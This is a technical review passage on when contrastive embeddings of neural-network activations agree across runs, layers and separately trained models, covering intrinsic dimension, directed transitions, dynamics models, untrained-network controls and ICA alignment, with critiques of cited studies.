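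$$\frac{1}{\hat d} = \operatorname{mean}_{i,\; j<k}\; \log\frac{r_k(i)}{r_j(i)},$$

where $r_j(i)$ is the distance from data point $i$ to its $j$th nearest neighbour, $k$ is 20, and the mean runs over all data points and their 19 nearest neighbours. In one dimension, the 20th neighbour is typically about 20 times as far away as the nearest. In 20 dimensions, it is only about 16% further away, so high estimates depend on small differences in distance.

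| Work | Intrinsic dimension | Width of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) | Peak of 19 to 22 in six models | 768 to 2,048 |
| *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) | Mostly 5 to 38 | 768 to 4,096 |

The estimated intrinsic dimension also depends on the layer. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds that it peaks in the middle layers of every model tested and peaks again in the late layers of some. These studies do not all measure the same thing. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) points out that a vision model gives one representation per image at each layer, while a language model gives one per token, so researchers first have to decide what counts as a data point. Consecutive tokens can be close neighbours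 because they share a context, which may lower the estimate.

An embedding with three coordinates is therefore unlikely to capture everything that varies in a typical layer. Data with an intrinsic dimension of 20 may need more than 20 coordinates. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional but needs two coordinates, and a discrete variable needs room in the embedding even though it adds nothing to the local dimension. Researchers can add coordinates until the held-out loss stops improving, then check whether any direction in the embedding has almost no variance.

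### Gaps between clusters

The flat-space recovery theorems assume a connected region of latent values. Runs that reach the exact optimum agree even without this assumption, but runs that only come close to it can arrange separate clusters differently with almost no increase in loss.

Activations often form clusters. In *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), Qwen3-4B acted as an agent in a text-based household simulation, and the hidden states in the model's 18th layer formed distinct groups for successful and failed attempts, which a linear classifier could separate. Image classes can form clusters too, as in Wang and Palmer's networks.

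Tokens are another source of gaps. At the input layer, before position information is added, the data can take only one value per vocabulary token, or about 150,000 values in the model that *Chaos in reason* (2026) examines. Later layers mix in context and produce hidden states that don't match any token's embedding. These states add many points between the original ones but may not fill the gaps.

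Researchers can link each data point to its nearest neighbours and see whether the network of links breaks into pieces. If the pieces persist as the dataset grows, the gaps are probably real. Fitting a separate linear map within each piece then shows whether the runs agree on the structure inside it, not just on which points belong together.

### Variation in the samples

With separate encoders, agreement between runs requires Roeder and colleagues' diversity condition. If positives depend only on which of six labels a text has, the labels supply at most five independent directions, so the optimal scores leave at least three directions of an eight-coordinate embedding unconstrained. A shared encoder with outputs of length one avoids this problem if it reaches the optimum, but more variation still makes the agreement test harder to pass by chance.

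Datasets for studying activations can be small. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) uses 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens and averages each prompt's hidden states at every layer. For GPT-2 Small, this gives 13 points per prompt, or 1,950 points from only 150 independent prompts. If each prompt counted as one independent sample, a linear fit between two unrelated 32-coordinate embeddings would have an expected in-sample $R^2$ of 32/149, or 0.21. The dataset suits the paper's purpose of comparing paths between controlled groups of prompts, but it would be small for training an encoder.

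After training, researchers can check the condition by subtracting one sample's embedding from all the others and calculating the singular values of the resulting matrix. A value near zero means the embeddings barely vary in some direction. This is a particular risk with prompts made from a template, because thousands of them may differ in only one or two ways.

### Why one encoder needs reversible pairs

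Recovery also requires the distribution of positives to match the similarity measure. For agreement, it is enough that the encoders can produce the optimal scores. When references and samples share an encoder, activations that change in a consistent direction cause problems for both recovery and agreement.

Consider a stationary process, whose statistics do not change over time, and let $\pi$ be the distribution of its points. Let $J(x,y)$ be the density with which $x$ is followed by $y$. If the positive is the next point and the negatives come from $\pi$, the optimal score is

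$$\psi(x,y) = \log\frac{J(x,y)}{\pi(x)\,\pi(y)} + C(x).$$

A shared encoder with a dot product gives $\psi(x,y) = \psi(y,x)$. Substituting the formula on both sides gives

$$J(x,y)\,e^{C(x)} = J(y,x)\,e^{C(y)} .$$

The free offset $C$ might seem able to absorb a difference between the two directions, but it cannot. Summing over all $y$ and dividing by $\pi(x)$ shows that $e^{C(x)}$ equals the average of $e^{C(y)}$ over the points $y$ that come just before $x$. At the point where $C$ is largest, this average can equal the maximum only if every preceding point has the same offset. Repeating the argument backwards in time covers every point, as long as the process can get from any point to any other. The offset is therefore constant, and

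$$J(x,y) = J(y,x).$$

A shared encoder can reach the optimum for a stationary process only if each transition is as common as its reverse. The same holds for a loss based on distance, since distances are symmetric too.

### A point moving around a circle

Suppose that a point on a circle advances by a fixed angle $\omega$ at each step, plus some noise. From angle $u$, the log density of the next angle $v$ is $\kappa\cos(v-u-\omega)$ plus a constant. Two separate encoders can reach the optimum with

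$$f(u) = (\cos(u+\omega), \sin(u+\omega)), \qquad g(v) = (\cos v, \sin v)$$

and a temperature of $1/\kappa$. The reference encoder moves each point forward to where its successor is likely to be.

One shared encoder cannot produce the required scores if the step is 90°. With the reference at 0°, a sample at 90° must score $\kappa + C(0°)$. With the roles exchanged, the expected successor is at 180°, opposite the sample at 0°, so the score must be $-\kappa + C(90°)$. A shared encoder gives both orders the same score, so $C(90°)$ must exceed $C(0°)$ by $2\kappa$. The offset must rise by another $2\kappa$ with each further quarter turn. After a full circle it would be $8\kappa$ higher at the same point, which is impossible.

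A symmetric score does best by treating steps of $+\omega$ and $-\omega$ as equally likely. Its loss is then above the optimum by at most one bit, the information about the direction of travel. If the noise is Gaussian and both the noise and the step are small compared with the circle, this gap is 0.007 bits when the step is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, 0.49 bits when they are equal, and 0.99 bits when the step is three times as large.

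The embedding can also end up with the wrong shape. With steps of 90°, noise of 5° and a temperature of 1, the true circle is a poor embedding because positives are at right angles to their references. Its loss is 0.24, whereas an encoder that maps everything to one point has a loss of 0. An encoder that winds the data around the circle four times puts points a quarter turn apart in the same place. Its loss is −0.71, close to the −0.76 of the two-encoder solution at that temperature. Any two runs that converge to this fourfold winding would have a cross-run $R^2$ of 1, but a linear readout of the true position would have an $R^2$ of 0.

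When each step is 5°, consecutive points are still near neighbours, and the true circle is still a good embedding. So directed motion does not always ruin an embedding, even when a shared encoder cannot reach the optimum.

### Text and layers

Text is written and read in one direction, and a transition such as "New" to "York" is much more common than its reverse. Each hidden state in a typical language model depends only on the current and earlier tokens.

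Layers have an even clearer direction, because layer 7 always follows layer 6. If the encoder can infer the layer from the activations, the log density ratio is finite for a forward pair and minus infinity for its reverse. *Representations in Motion* (2026) describes a rotation of activations from layer to layer, much like the circle example. This rotation appears in averages over many prompts, so the path of a single prompt may look different.

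Pandey and colleagues report that the patterns in their layer paths disappear when they shuffle the layers. This shows that the order matters but does not test the direction, because a path has the same length and turning angles in reverse.

A direct test for direction is to train a classifier to distinguish real pairs of consecutive points from reversed pairs. If it does no better than chance on held-out data, the test gives no evidence of direction. In the circle example, one bit minus the best possible classifier's cross-entropy in bits equals the smallest excess loss a symmetric score can have.

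Researchers who do not need the direction can remove it by choosing at random which point in each pair is the reference, which makes the pairs symmetric. Image training pairs are often symmetric already, because they are two randomly altered copies of the same photograph and either copy can be the reference. If researchers need the direction, they can use separate encoders or learn the motion.

### Learning the dynamics

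González Laiz and colleagues keep a shared encoder $h$ but add a dynamics model $\hat f$, which moves the reference's embedding forward before comparing it with the sample. The score is

$$\psi(y,y') = -\lVert \hat f(h(y)) - h(y')\rVert^2 - \alpha(y'),$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are data points and $\alpha$ is the correction for an uneven marginal. In the circle example, $\hat f$ would be a rotation by $\omega$.

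Their theorem assumes that the latent variables follow $x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$, where $f$ is invertible and the noise $\varepsilon_t$ is Gaussian with the same covariance at every step. The mixing function $g$ must be injective, and training must reach the global minimum with unlimited data. The embedding is then affine in the latent variables, $h(g(x)) = Lx + b$, and the learned dynamics match the true ones in the embedding's coordinates:

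$$\hat f(z) = L f\big(L^{-1}(z-b)\big) + b .$$

To see why, write $r(x) = h(g(x))$ for the embedding of latent value $x$. The correction removes the marginal from the optimal score, which leaves

$$\lVert \hat f(r(x)) - r(x')\rVert^2 = (f(x)-x')^\top \Lambda\, (f(x)-x') + c(x),$$

where $\Lambda$ is the inverse of the noise covariance, up to a constant factor. Differentiating with respect to both $x$ and $x'$ gives

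$$J_r(x')^\top J_{\hat f}(r(x))\, J_r(x) = \Lambda J_f(x).$$

The right side does not depend on $x'$, so $J_r$ must be constant and $r$ must be affine. Differentiating the earlier equation twice with respect to $x'$ gives $L^\top L = \Lambda$. The embedding therefore stretches low-noise directions and compresses high-noise ones, and is determined up to a rotation or reflection and a shift. Let $e(x)$ be the difference between the predicted embedding $\hat f(r(x))$ and the embedding of $f(x)$. Expanding the square leaves a term $2e(x)^\top L(f(x)-x')$ that would change with $x'$ unless $e(x)$ is zero, so the prediction is exact.

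A corollary states that contrastive learning without a dynamics model cannot identify latent dynamics, since setting $\hat f(z) = z$ would force the true $f$ to be the identity too. The corollary assumes that $\alpha$ exactly cancels the marginal. With a freely learned $\alpha$, a shared encoder can fit the earlier example in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, because that process is time-reversible. It cannot fit a rotation with any $\alpha$, because a rotation is not time-reversible.

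González Laiz and colleagues tested the method on simulated series of a million points, which a random network mixed into 50 dimensions. For more complex motion, they used a switching model, which holds a set of matrices and selects the one that best predicts the next point. The table gives the mean $R^2$ with the true latent variables.

| True motion | No dynamics model | Linear model | Switching model |
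|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps only | 99.6% | 99.3% | Not reported |
| Rotation | 73.6% | 99.0% | Not reported |
| Switching between rotations | 76.8% | Not reported | 99.5% |
| Lorenz system (chaotic) | 41.0% | 81.2% | 94.1% |
| Lorenz system, small steps and large noise | 99.7% | 98.3% | 94.1% |

The results for rotation without a dynamics model had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. In the last row, where noise dominates the directed motion, the simplest model does best. González Laiz and colleagues suggest this is why CEBRA's time-only mode has worked without a dynamics model on real recordings.

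Recovering the latent variables did not always mean recovering their dynamics. For the Lorenz system, the switching model's one-step predictions had an $R^2$ of 93.9% with the true dynamics, but a control that predicted no movement scored 93.7%. For switching rotations, the model scored 99.9% and the control 95.2%.

The experiments are mainly simulations with known latent variables, and the assumption of constant Gaussian noise may not hold for language models. For a fixed prompt and fixed weights, the step from one layer to the next is normally deterministic. The apparent randomness comes from whatever the chosen latent variables leave out, and it may not be Gaussian or equally large at every layer.

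### Emotion labels

Few published studies have applied CEBRA to activations or embeddings from artificial networks. Besides Hawes and Nolan's work on recurrent networks, two studies use language models, both with emotion labels. Most studies still apply CEBRA to brain data, as in *BRAID* (2025), a study of neural activity and behaviour.

*Towards the Identification of Latent Structures in Language Embeddings* (NeurIPS 2025 workshop) trained CEBRA on embeddings of emotion-labelled texts, using the labels as the auxiliary variable. In these preliminary experiments, the low-dimensional space was linearly separable, and runs from different random initialisations agreed up to linear maps. The abstract doesn't report $R^2$, the number of coordinates or the number of labels. It describes the agreement as empirical support for practical identifiability and leaves open how to interpret the label-related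 latent variables.

Discrete labels make both results less surprising. If a positive must share the reference's label, the ideal score depends only on the labels, so differences between two joyful texts do not affect it. An encoder can get close to the lowest loss by giving each emotion its own tight cluster. With enough coordinates, such clusters are linearly separable, and a linear map can match one run's clusters to another's however each run arranges them.

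More structure can enter when the text does not fully determine the label. Let $P(c \mid x)$ be the probability that a text like $x$ has label $c$, and let $\pi_c$ be that label's overall frequency. Averaged over labels, the density ratio becomes

$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y)} = \sum_c \frac{P(c \mid x)\,P(c \mid y)}{\pi_c}.$$

With two equally common labels, the ratio is 2 for two clear examples of the same label and 1 if either text is completely ambiguous. An encoder that generalises instead of memorising labels can therefore place ambiguous texts between the clusters. Runs may also agree on these positions, but the positions reflect only the label probabilities, which an ordinary emotion classifier also estimates. Comparing the CEBRA embedding with such a classifier's output would show whether the embedding contains anything more.

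The loss also affects the distances between emotions. *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026) explains that one label-supervised contrastive loss separates the labels by 90° in high dimensions, while another is designed to arrange them in a ring. Neither arrangement alone is evidence of how the language model represents emotions.

Wu and colleagues used CEBRA to embed sparse autoencoder features from Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B in three dimensions. They used 9,215 English and 6,780 Chinese words associated with 26 emotions. Emotions with similar valence (pleasantness) tended to lie near each other, and each dimension correlated significantly with human ratings of valence and arousal.

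The grouping suggests some shared structure, but the significance test is weak evidence for it. If the 26 emotions had random positions, a coordinate would typically have a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative, with their average valence. The test treats the 9,215 words as independent, so even a correlation of 0.04 would be significant at the reported level. Shuffling the valence ratings among the 26 emotions instead of among words would give a fairer test.

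*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) finds an emotional subspace in Llama 3.1, OLMo and Ministral without using a contrastive loss. It applies a singular value decomposition, the calculation behind PCA, to the models' activations on texts rewritten in different emotions. The average direction of each emotion in this synthetic set was similar to its direction in eight human-written datasets, with mean cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94. But linear classifiers in the subspace identified the emotion of individual texts only 39% to 47% of the time on average.

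### Checks for each assumption

In the table, "agreement" refers to runs at the exact optimum unless it says otherwise.

| Assumption | Agreement between runs | Recovery of latent variables | What is known about activations | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform marginal | Not needed | Needed, unless the loss corrects for it | Token frequencies are uneven, and 20 of 24 open models had massive activations | Resample common tokens, drop outlier tokens and compare the embeddings |
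| Injective mixing | Not needed | Needed | Different prompts almost surely give different hidden states, but this does not ensure a smooth inverse | Decode a candidate variable from held-out data |
| Known number of latent variables | Spare outputs can break it | Needed in most theorems | Intrinsic dimension is often about 5 to 38 and changes between layers | Vary the number of outputs and compare held-out losses |
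| Connected support | Not needed at the optimum, but gaps can break it nearby | Needed in flat space | Classes, outcomes and outlier tokens can form separate clusters | Link nearest neighbours, then compare runs within each cluster |
| Enough variation | Needed with separate encoders | Needed | Depends on the prompts and labels | Check the singular values of differences between sample embeddings |
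| Positives that match the similarity measure | The encoders must be able to produce the optimal scores | Needed | Text and layers are directed, which a shared encoder cannot fit exactly | Train a classifier to detect reversed pairs, and compare losses with and without a dynamics model |

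## Comparing embeddings across layers and separately trained networks

Researchers can calculate a cross-run $R^2$ between two encoders trained on the same activations, between embeddings of two layers of one base network, or between embeddings of two separately trained base networks. The formula is the same for all three comparisons, but the premises the theorems require and the conclusions a high score supports are different for each.

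### Three comparisons

If only the encoder's seed changes, both encoders receive the same data, so the agreement theorem applies directly. A high score then shows that encoder training is repeatable on these activations, but not what would happen if someone retrained the base network.

Encoders trained on two layers or two base networks receive different data. Schneider and colleagues' Proposition 4 covers this case because it allows two datasets with the same latent variables. Each set of activations must be an injective function of those latent variables, and the latent variables of references, positives and negatives must have the same joint distribution in both datasets. Researchers can meet the second condition by using the same inputs and pairs for both encoders.

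| Comparison | Premises added to the agreement theorem | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder seeds, same activations | None | Encoder training is repeatable |
| Two layers of one base network | Both layers keep the same latent variables, and the pairs match | Both layers contain the information that the pairs depend on |
| Two base networks | As for layers, and the rows match (for text, usually the same tokens) | Both networks contain that information |

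Layers of a transformer may not all keep the same latent variables. The input layer contains no context, so it may lack information the encoder needs if the pairs depend on the topic of a text. Similar embeddings are unsurprising for neighbouring layers, because each layer adds an update to the activations it receives. If the update is uncorrelated with those activations and supplies 10% of the new variance, the old activations predict the new ones with an $R^2$ of 0.9.

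Researchers who compare embeddings from different base networks also need to compare embeddings from the same base network. Five base networks with five encoder runs each give 25 embeddings and 600 ordered pairs, of which 100 share a base network. If scores average 0.80 within base networks and 0.78 between them, nearly all the disagreement comes from training the encoders. A researcher who saw only the 0.78 might attribute the disagreement to the base networks.

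### Shared pairs lead to shared optima

Suppose researchers choose pairs by time index or label and give both base networks the same inputs. Let $s$ be the input up to the current time step, and let $a(s)$ and $b(s)$ be the activations it produces in the two networks. The sampling rule picks a positive input $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s)$ and a negative with probability $q(s')$. If neither network gives two inputs the same activations, going from inputs to activations only renames the data points. The optimal score is then

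$$\psi^*(s, s') = \log\frac{p(s' \mid s)}{q(s')} + C(s)$$

for both networks. If $f$ and $f'$ are the two encoders and the samples vary enough, the agreement theorem gives

$$f'(b(s)) = A\, f(a(s))$$

for one invertible matrix $A$.

This argument does not depend on what either base network has learned. The input itself can serve as the latent variable, so the argument only requires that different inputs produce different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this almost surely holds even for an untrained transformer.

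For example, researchers might use twelve prompts, one for each hour on a clock face, and choose positives and negatives as in the circular track example. A shared encoder that outputs two-dimensional unit vectors, with the matching temperature, then reaches the optimum only by placing the hours in order around a circle. A trained network might already represent the hours as a ring, while an untrained network gives them twelve unrelated vectors. A flexible encoder can turn either set of activations into the same circle, so the cross-network $R^2$ is 1. The circle comes from the sampling rule and would appear even if neither network represented time as a circle.

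A low $R^2$ can mean that a layer has lost information. If one layer's activations were identical for opposite hours, such as one and seven, any encoder's embeddings of those hours would also be identical. Those embeddings would have no linear relation to the circle, and $R^2$ would be 0 in both directions. But a low $R^2$ can also mean that an encoder was too small or wasn't trained for long enough.

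A high cross-network score therefore shows that both networks preserve the information the pairs depend on in a form these encoders can extract, but not that the networks arrange it in the same way. Held-out inputs make the test more demanding. If the encoders train on ten of the twelve hours, they can place the other two by interpolation when the hours form a ring, but not when they are twelve unrelated vectors.

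Researchers could also choose each positive from the reference's nearest neighbours in the network's own activations. The optimal scores would then depend on the geometry of those activations, so two networks' scores could differ even if both were trained to the optimum.

### The control with an untrained base network

Researchers can measure how much agreement the inputs and pairs produce on their own by replacing one trained base network with a randomly initialised one of the same architecture. They keep the inputs, pairs, encoder and number of training steps the same.

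Suppose two trained networks have a held-out cross-network $R^2$ of 0.95. If a trained and an untrained network reach 0.93, the inputs, the pairs and the architecture can account for nearly all of the agreement. If the trained and untrained networks reach only 0.40, training the base networks probably made the relevant information easier to extract. An encoder trained directly on the input tokens is a useful second baseline because it needs no base network.

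A gap between trained and untrained networks can arise simply because untrained activations have a different scale, which can slow the encoder's training. Researchers should therefore standardise the coordinates first. They should also try encoders of several sizes. If a larger encoder closes the gap, the untrained activations contained the information, but in a form that was harder to extract.

The ceiling on goodness of fit normally depends on the data, but with shared pairs it is the same for every network that keeps the inputs distinguishable. Researchers can therefore compare goodness of fit across networks even in the time-only mode, where they don't know the ceiling. For example, if the encoder reaches 2.1 bits on held-out data from the trained network and 1.2 bits from the untrained one, it could extract 0.9 bits more from the trained network.

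Comparing activations directly avoids the influence of the pairs. If an invertible linear map relates two networks' activations, an encoder for one network can be adapted to the other by changing its first layer, and its loss and embedding stay the same. Embeddings can match even when no such map relates the activations, as the clock example shows, so similar activations are stronger evidence than similar embeddings.

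### The last layer of a language model

The agreement theorem also applies to language models themselves, with the last hidden state as the reference's embedding and the next tokens as the samples. It predicts that if two models of equal width have the same next-token probabilities, and their token vectors vary enough, their last hidden states are linearly related.

In 2020, Roeder and colleagues looked for this relation in four pretrained GPT-2 models of different sizes. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each model and recorded the activations at the last layer and three earlier ones. They then applied SVCCA to every pair of models, keeping 16, 64, 256 or 768 principal components, and averaged the correlations. As they had expected, the last layers were much more alike across models than the earlier ones.

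This experiment supports the theorem only indirectly. The four models did not meet its assumptions because they differed in width and their output probabilities were not identical. They also differed in depth, so although their last layers serve the same function, an earlier layer in a small model may have no close counterpart in a larger one. This could also explain the lower correlations in earlier layers. The experiment included no untrained models to show how much similarity the shared sentences alone would produce.

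The linear relation that Marconato and colleagues proved for the directions that affect the scores also holds between models of different width. Suppose two models with two- and three-dimensional hidden states give identical probabilities, and the wider model's third coordinate affects no token's score. If the wider model's three coordinates have equal variance and the third is uncorrelated with the others, a linear regression from the wider model's hidden states to the narrower model's has an $R^2$ of 1, but the reverse regression has an $R^2$ of only 2/3.

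Some linear properties must therefore be present in all models with the same next-token distribution or in none of them. For instance, the difference between the token vectors for "easy" and "easiest" might be parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that, within the directions that affect the model's predictions, the two differences are parallel exactly when the log odds of the first pair are the same multiple of the log odds of the second in every context. Models with the same next-token distribution share these log odds, so if the differences are parallel in one model, they are parallel in all of them. Outside those directions, vectors that are parallel in one model may not be parallel in another.

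A similar result holds for some linear readouts. Suppose we append the question "Is the text written in English?" to a passage, and the hidden state after the question is an affine function of the hidden state before it. Then a linear readout of the earlier state can reproduce the model's relative probabilities for "yes" and "no". If the readout uses only directions that affect next-token prediction, an equivalent readout exists in every model with the same distribution.

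These results assume that the models share a vocabulary and have exactly equal output distributions. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that even optimal training may not produce equal distributions, because a model of fixed width may be unable to represent the true one. The softmax also gives every sequence a positive probability, although some sequences never occur in real text.

### How similar the outputs are

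*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how far actual models are from having equal outputs. It uses Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size, it compares models trained from five seeds by averaging the KL divergence between their next-token distributions over 4,662 tokens of text.

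The models did not simply become more alike as they trained:

| Training steps (approximate) | Similarity between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost unchanged | Predictions remain nearly uniform |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Overall token frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | How to use context |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly, and faster in larger models | Better use of context |

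The smallest models were about as dissimilar at the end of training as at the start. Prediction loss fell steadily throughout, so models can improve while becoming less alike. Models can also be similar because they have all learned something simple. Around step 256, the models made little use of context, so their similarity at that point was not evidence that they would later use context in the same way.

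The final averages combine very different results for different tokens. Predictions converged better for frequent tokens and function words, such as determiners and pronouns, than for rare tokens and content words. For rare tokens, the models' predictions ended up less alike than at initialisation. In a list of example tokens, the divergence ranged from 0.01 to 2.9, with middle values around 0.41. In the earlier example with four clusters, a divergence of 0.13 was compatible with an $R^2$ of only 0.5, so a divergence of 0.41 does not guarantee similar activations.

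Fehlauer and colleagues found similar phases when models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The largest Pythia model they studied is very small by current standards, and the trend with size suggests that larger models may agree more. But all of these results concern outputs, so they do not show how closely the models' activations match.

### Inner layers and ignored information

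Even identical outputs do not determine an inner layer. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, gives a simple construction. Let $h(x)$ be the activations at some layer and $c$ the rest of the network. We can append any function $q(x)$ of the input and let the rest of the network ignore it:

$$h^q(x) = (h(x), q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, v) = c(u).$$

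The outputs are unchanged, but the layer now contains extra information. If $q(x)$ has a large variance, it can dominate an $R^2$ between the two versions of the layer. A theorem about inner layers therefore needs an assumption that excludes information that doesn't affect the outputs.

Nelson and colleagues make such an assumption about the part of the network after the inner layer, which they call $g$. It must be smooth and injective, and it must roughly preserve distances. For nearby activations $z$ and $z'$,

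$$\frac{1}{1+L}\lVert z-z'\rVert \le \lVert g(z)-g(z')\rVert \le (1+L)\lVert z-z'\rVert .$$

The number $1+L$ is a bi-Lipschitz constant. If $L = 0$, $g$ preserves the distances between nearby points exactly. Under the lower bound, every change in the activations must change the output by a comparable amount, so no information in them is ignored. The activations must also fill a convex region, which is one that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

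Suppose two networks have identical outputs and their later parts are $g$ and $g'$. Applying $g$ and then the inverse of $g'$ turns the first network's inner activations into the second's. Each of these two steps changes distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, so together they change them by at most $(1+L)^2$. A map that nearly preserves all distances must be close to a rigid map. Nelson and colleagues use a theorem of this kind to show that some rigid map matches the two sets of activations with an error of at most

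$$\epsilon = c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the diameter of the set of activations and $c_D$ depends only on the number of dimensions $D$.

For three dimensions, $c_D$ is about 18.8. If $L = 0.1$, the error bound is 8.6 times the diameter, which is too large to be useful. The bound is smaller than the diameter only if $L$ is below about 0.0014, which means the later layers stretch or shrink distances by less than 0.14%. The theorem explains why a network that preserves distances should have more consistent inner layers, but its numerical guarantee is unlikely to apply to ordinary networks. Nelson and colleagues also say that the bi-Lipschitz assumption is hard to test.

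Applying the theorem to language models raises a further problem. The proof needs two networks with exactly equal outputs, but the application takes the last hidden state as the output, and equal token probabilities determine that state only up to a linear map. If we choose the last hidden state as the inner layer too, $g$ is the identity and $L = 0$, so the theorem would imply that two optimal models differ only by a rigid map. That is false, because we can double one coordinate of the hidden state and halve the matching coordinate of every token vector without changing any probability. The argument works if we instead take the token scores as the output, after subtracting their mean to remove the free offset. The final weight matrix then belongs to $g$, so it must also nearly preserve distances.

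### Fixing the coordinates with ICA

When two runs differ by a rotation, researchers can't compare their individual coordinates. Nelson and colleagues remove the rotation by processing each run separately. They first whiten the activations, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. This turns any invertible linear relation between two runs into a rotation or reflection. They then use ICA to find the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible by a chosen measure. The two runs should then differ only in the order and signs of their coordinates.

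They prove that a small mismatch between runs stays small after this procedure if ICA converges to a clearly defined optimum. The runs can agree even if the latent variables are not independent, because they only need to share the same optimum. But if the activations are Gaussian, every rotation of the whitened data has the same distribution, so ICA cannot distinguish between rotations.

Nelson and colleagues tested this on pairs of pretrained models. The table gives the average error for each type of map as a share of the diameter. The masked autoencoders are networks that learn to fill in hidden parts of their input, and in one of the two pairs the models differ in size.

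| Pair of models | Reordering and sign flips | Rigid map with scaling | Linear map | ICA, then reordering and sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 0.175 |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

ICA, which finds the rotation without using the other run, achieved 25% to 59% of the improvement from a fitted rigid map. The theory predicts a rigid relation for the autoencoders and a linear one for Pythia, but allowing a general linear map reduced the error by more than half for the autoencoders and by only 13% for Pythia.

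Nelson and colleagues describe the linear match for Pythia as excellent, but their error of 0.131, measured relative to the diameter of the set of activations, is hard to interpret without knowing how spread out the activations are. If a typical activation lies 0.7 diameters from the mean, the error corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.96. If a few outliers enlarge the diameter and the typical distance is only 0.15 diameters, $R^2$ is about 0.24. They fitted and scored the maps on the same data, which came from the models' training sets. For Pythia and ResNet-18 they used only the layer just before the output, so the experiment does not test the claim about inner layers of language models.

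In a smaller experiment, Nelson and colleagues tested the role of $L$ more directly. They trained pairs of autoencoders to compress each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers and then reconstruct the image. The weight matrices preserved lengths, so distortion came mainly from the activation function, which multiplied negative values by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The decoder had three layers, so its bi-Lipschitz constant was at most $1/\alpha^3$, or 1.37 for $\alpha = 0.9$. The two runs in each pair agreed more closely as the measured distortion fell.

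Reconstruction also got worse. At $\alpha = 1$, the autoencoder is linear and its best solution is essentially PCA, so agreement between seeds is unsurprising. The experiment supports the predicted trend but also shows that researchers can raise consistency by making a model less expressive.

Recovering the true latent variables requires further assumptions. Nelson and colleagues prove approximate recovery for autoencoders if reconstruction is perfect, the latent variables are independent and non-Gaussian, and the mixing function nearly preserves distances. On four image datasets with known latent variables, ICA raised the average score for how well each coordinate isolated one variable from 0.39 to 0.65. However, they used the true variables to select the best models.

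They also applied ICA to a large model of cell images, where the true latent variables are unknown. The task was to detect genetic changes in cells from plates that were not used to train the classifier. For the gene *MTOR*, the score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.663 to 0.690 with whitening and 0.705 with ICA, while a random rotation after whitening gave 0.679. The ICA rotation was therefore more useful than a random one, though the gain was small.

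### Maps that work in one direction

Chan, Boumasmoud and colleagues, in *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* (2024), study affine maps between the activations of separately trained language models. For models $h$ and $g$, they define the distance

$$d(h, g) = \inf_{\psi}\, \sup_{y}\, \lVert h(y) - \psi(g(y)) \rVert,$$

where $y$ ranges over all texts and $\psi$ over invertible affine maps. The distance is the largest error that remains after the best map from $g$ to $h$. Only $g$ can change, because if both could, shrinking them to a point would always give a distance of zero.

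As with the regression $R^2$, the direction matters. If $g$ can match $h$ exactly, or arbitrarily closely, the activations of $h$ cannot span more dimensions than those of $g$. They may span fewer, in which case the reverse map can fail. Chan and colleagues also prove that if $g$ can nearly match $h$, a linear classifier on $g$ can nearly reproduce the predictions of any given linear classifier on $h$. The bound on the difference between their predictions grows with the size of the classifier's weights. A researcher who wants to transfer a linear classifier from $h$ to $g$ therefore needs a good map from $g$ to $h$, but doesn't need one from $h$ to $g$.

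They tested this on 25 MultiBERT models, which have the same architecture but different training seeds, and on two other language models, ELECTRA and RoBERTa. Some models were consistently easier to map to than others, whichever model the map started from. On three of the language tasks, how easy a model was to map to correlated with the number of dimensions its activations effectively spanned, with rank correlations of 0.31, 0.39 and 0.61. How easy a model was to map from did not correlate significantly with that number. Mapping between two models can therefore be easier in one direction than the other, even when the models differ only in their seed.

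Chan and colleagues then asked whether linear classifiers make more similar predictions when the activations are closer. For a sentiment task, the alignment error after the best rotation correlated at 0.94 with the difference in predictions. But the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, was about 0.1. A few unusual models can produce this combination, so the high correlation does not show that alignment error predicts differences between typical pairs. The significance tests also treat pairs of models as independent, which they are not.
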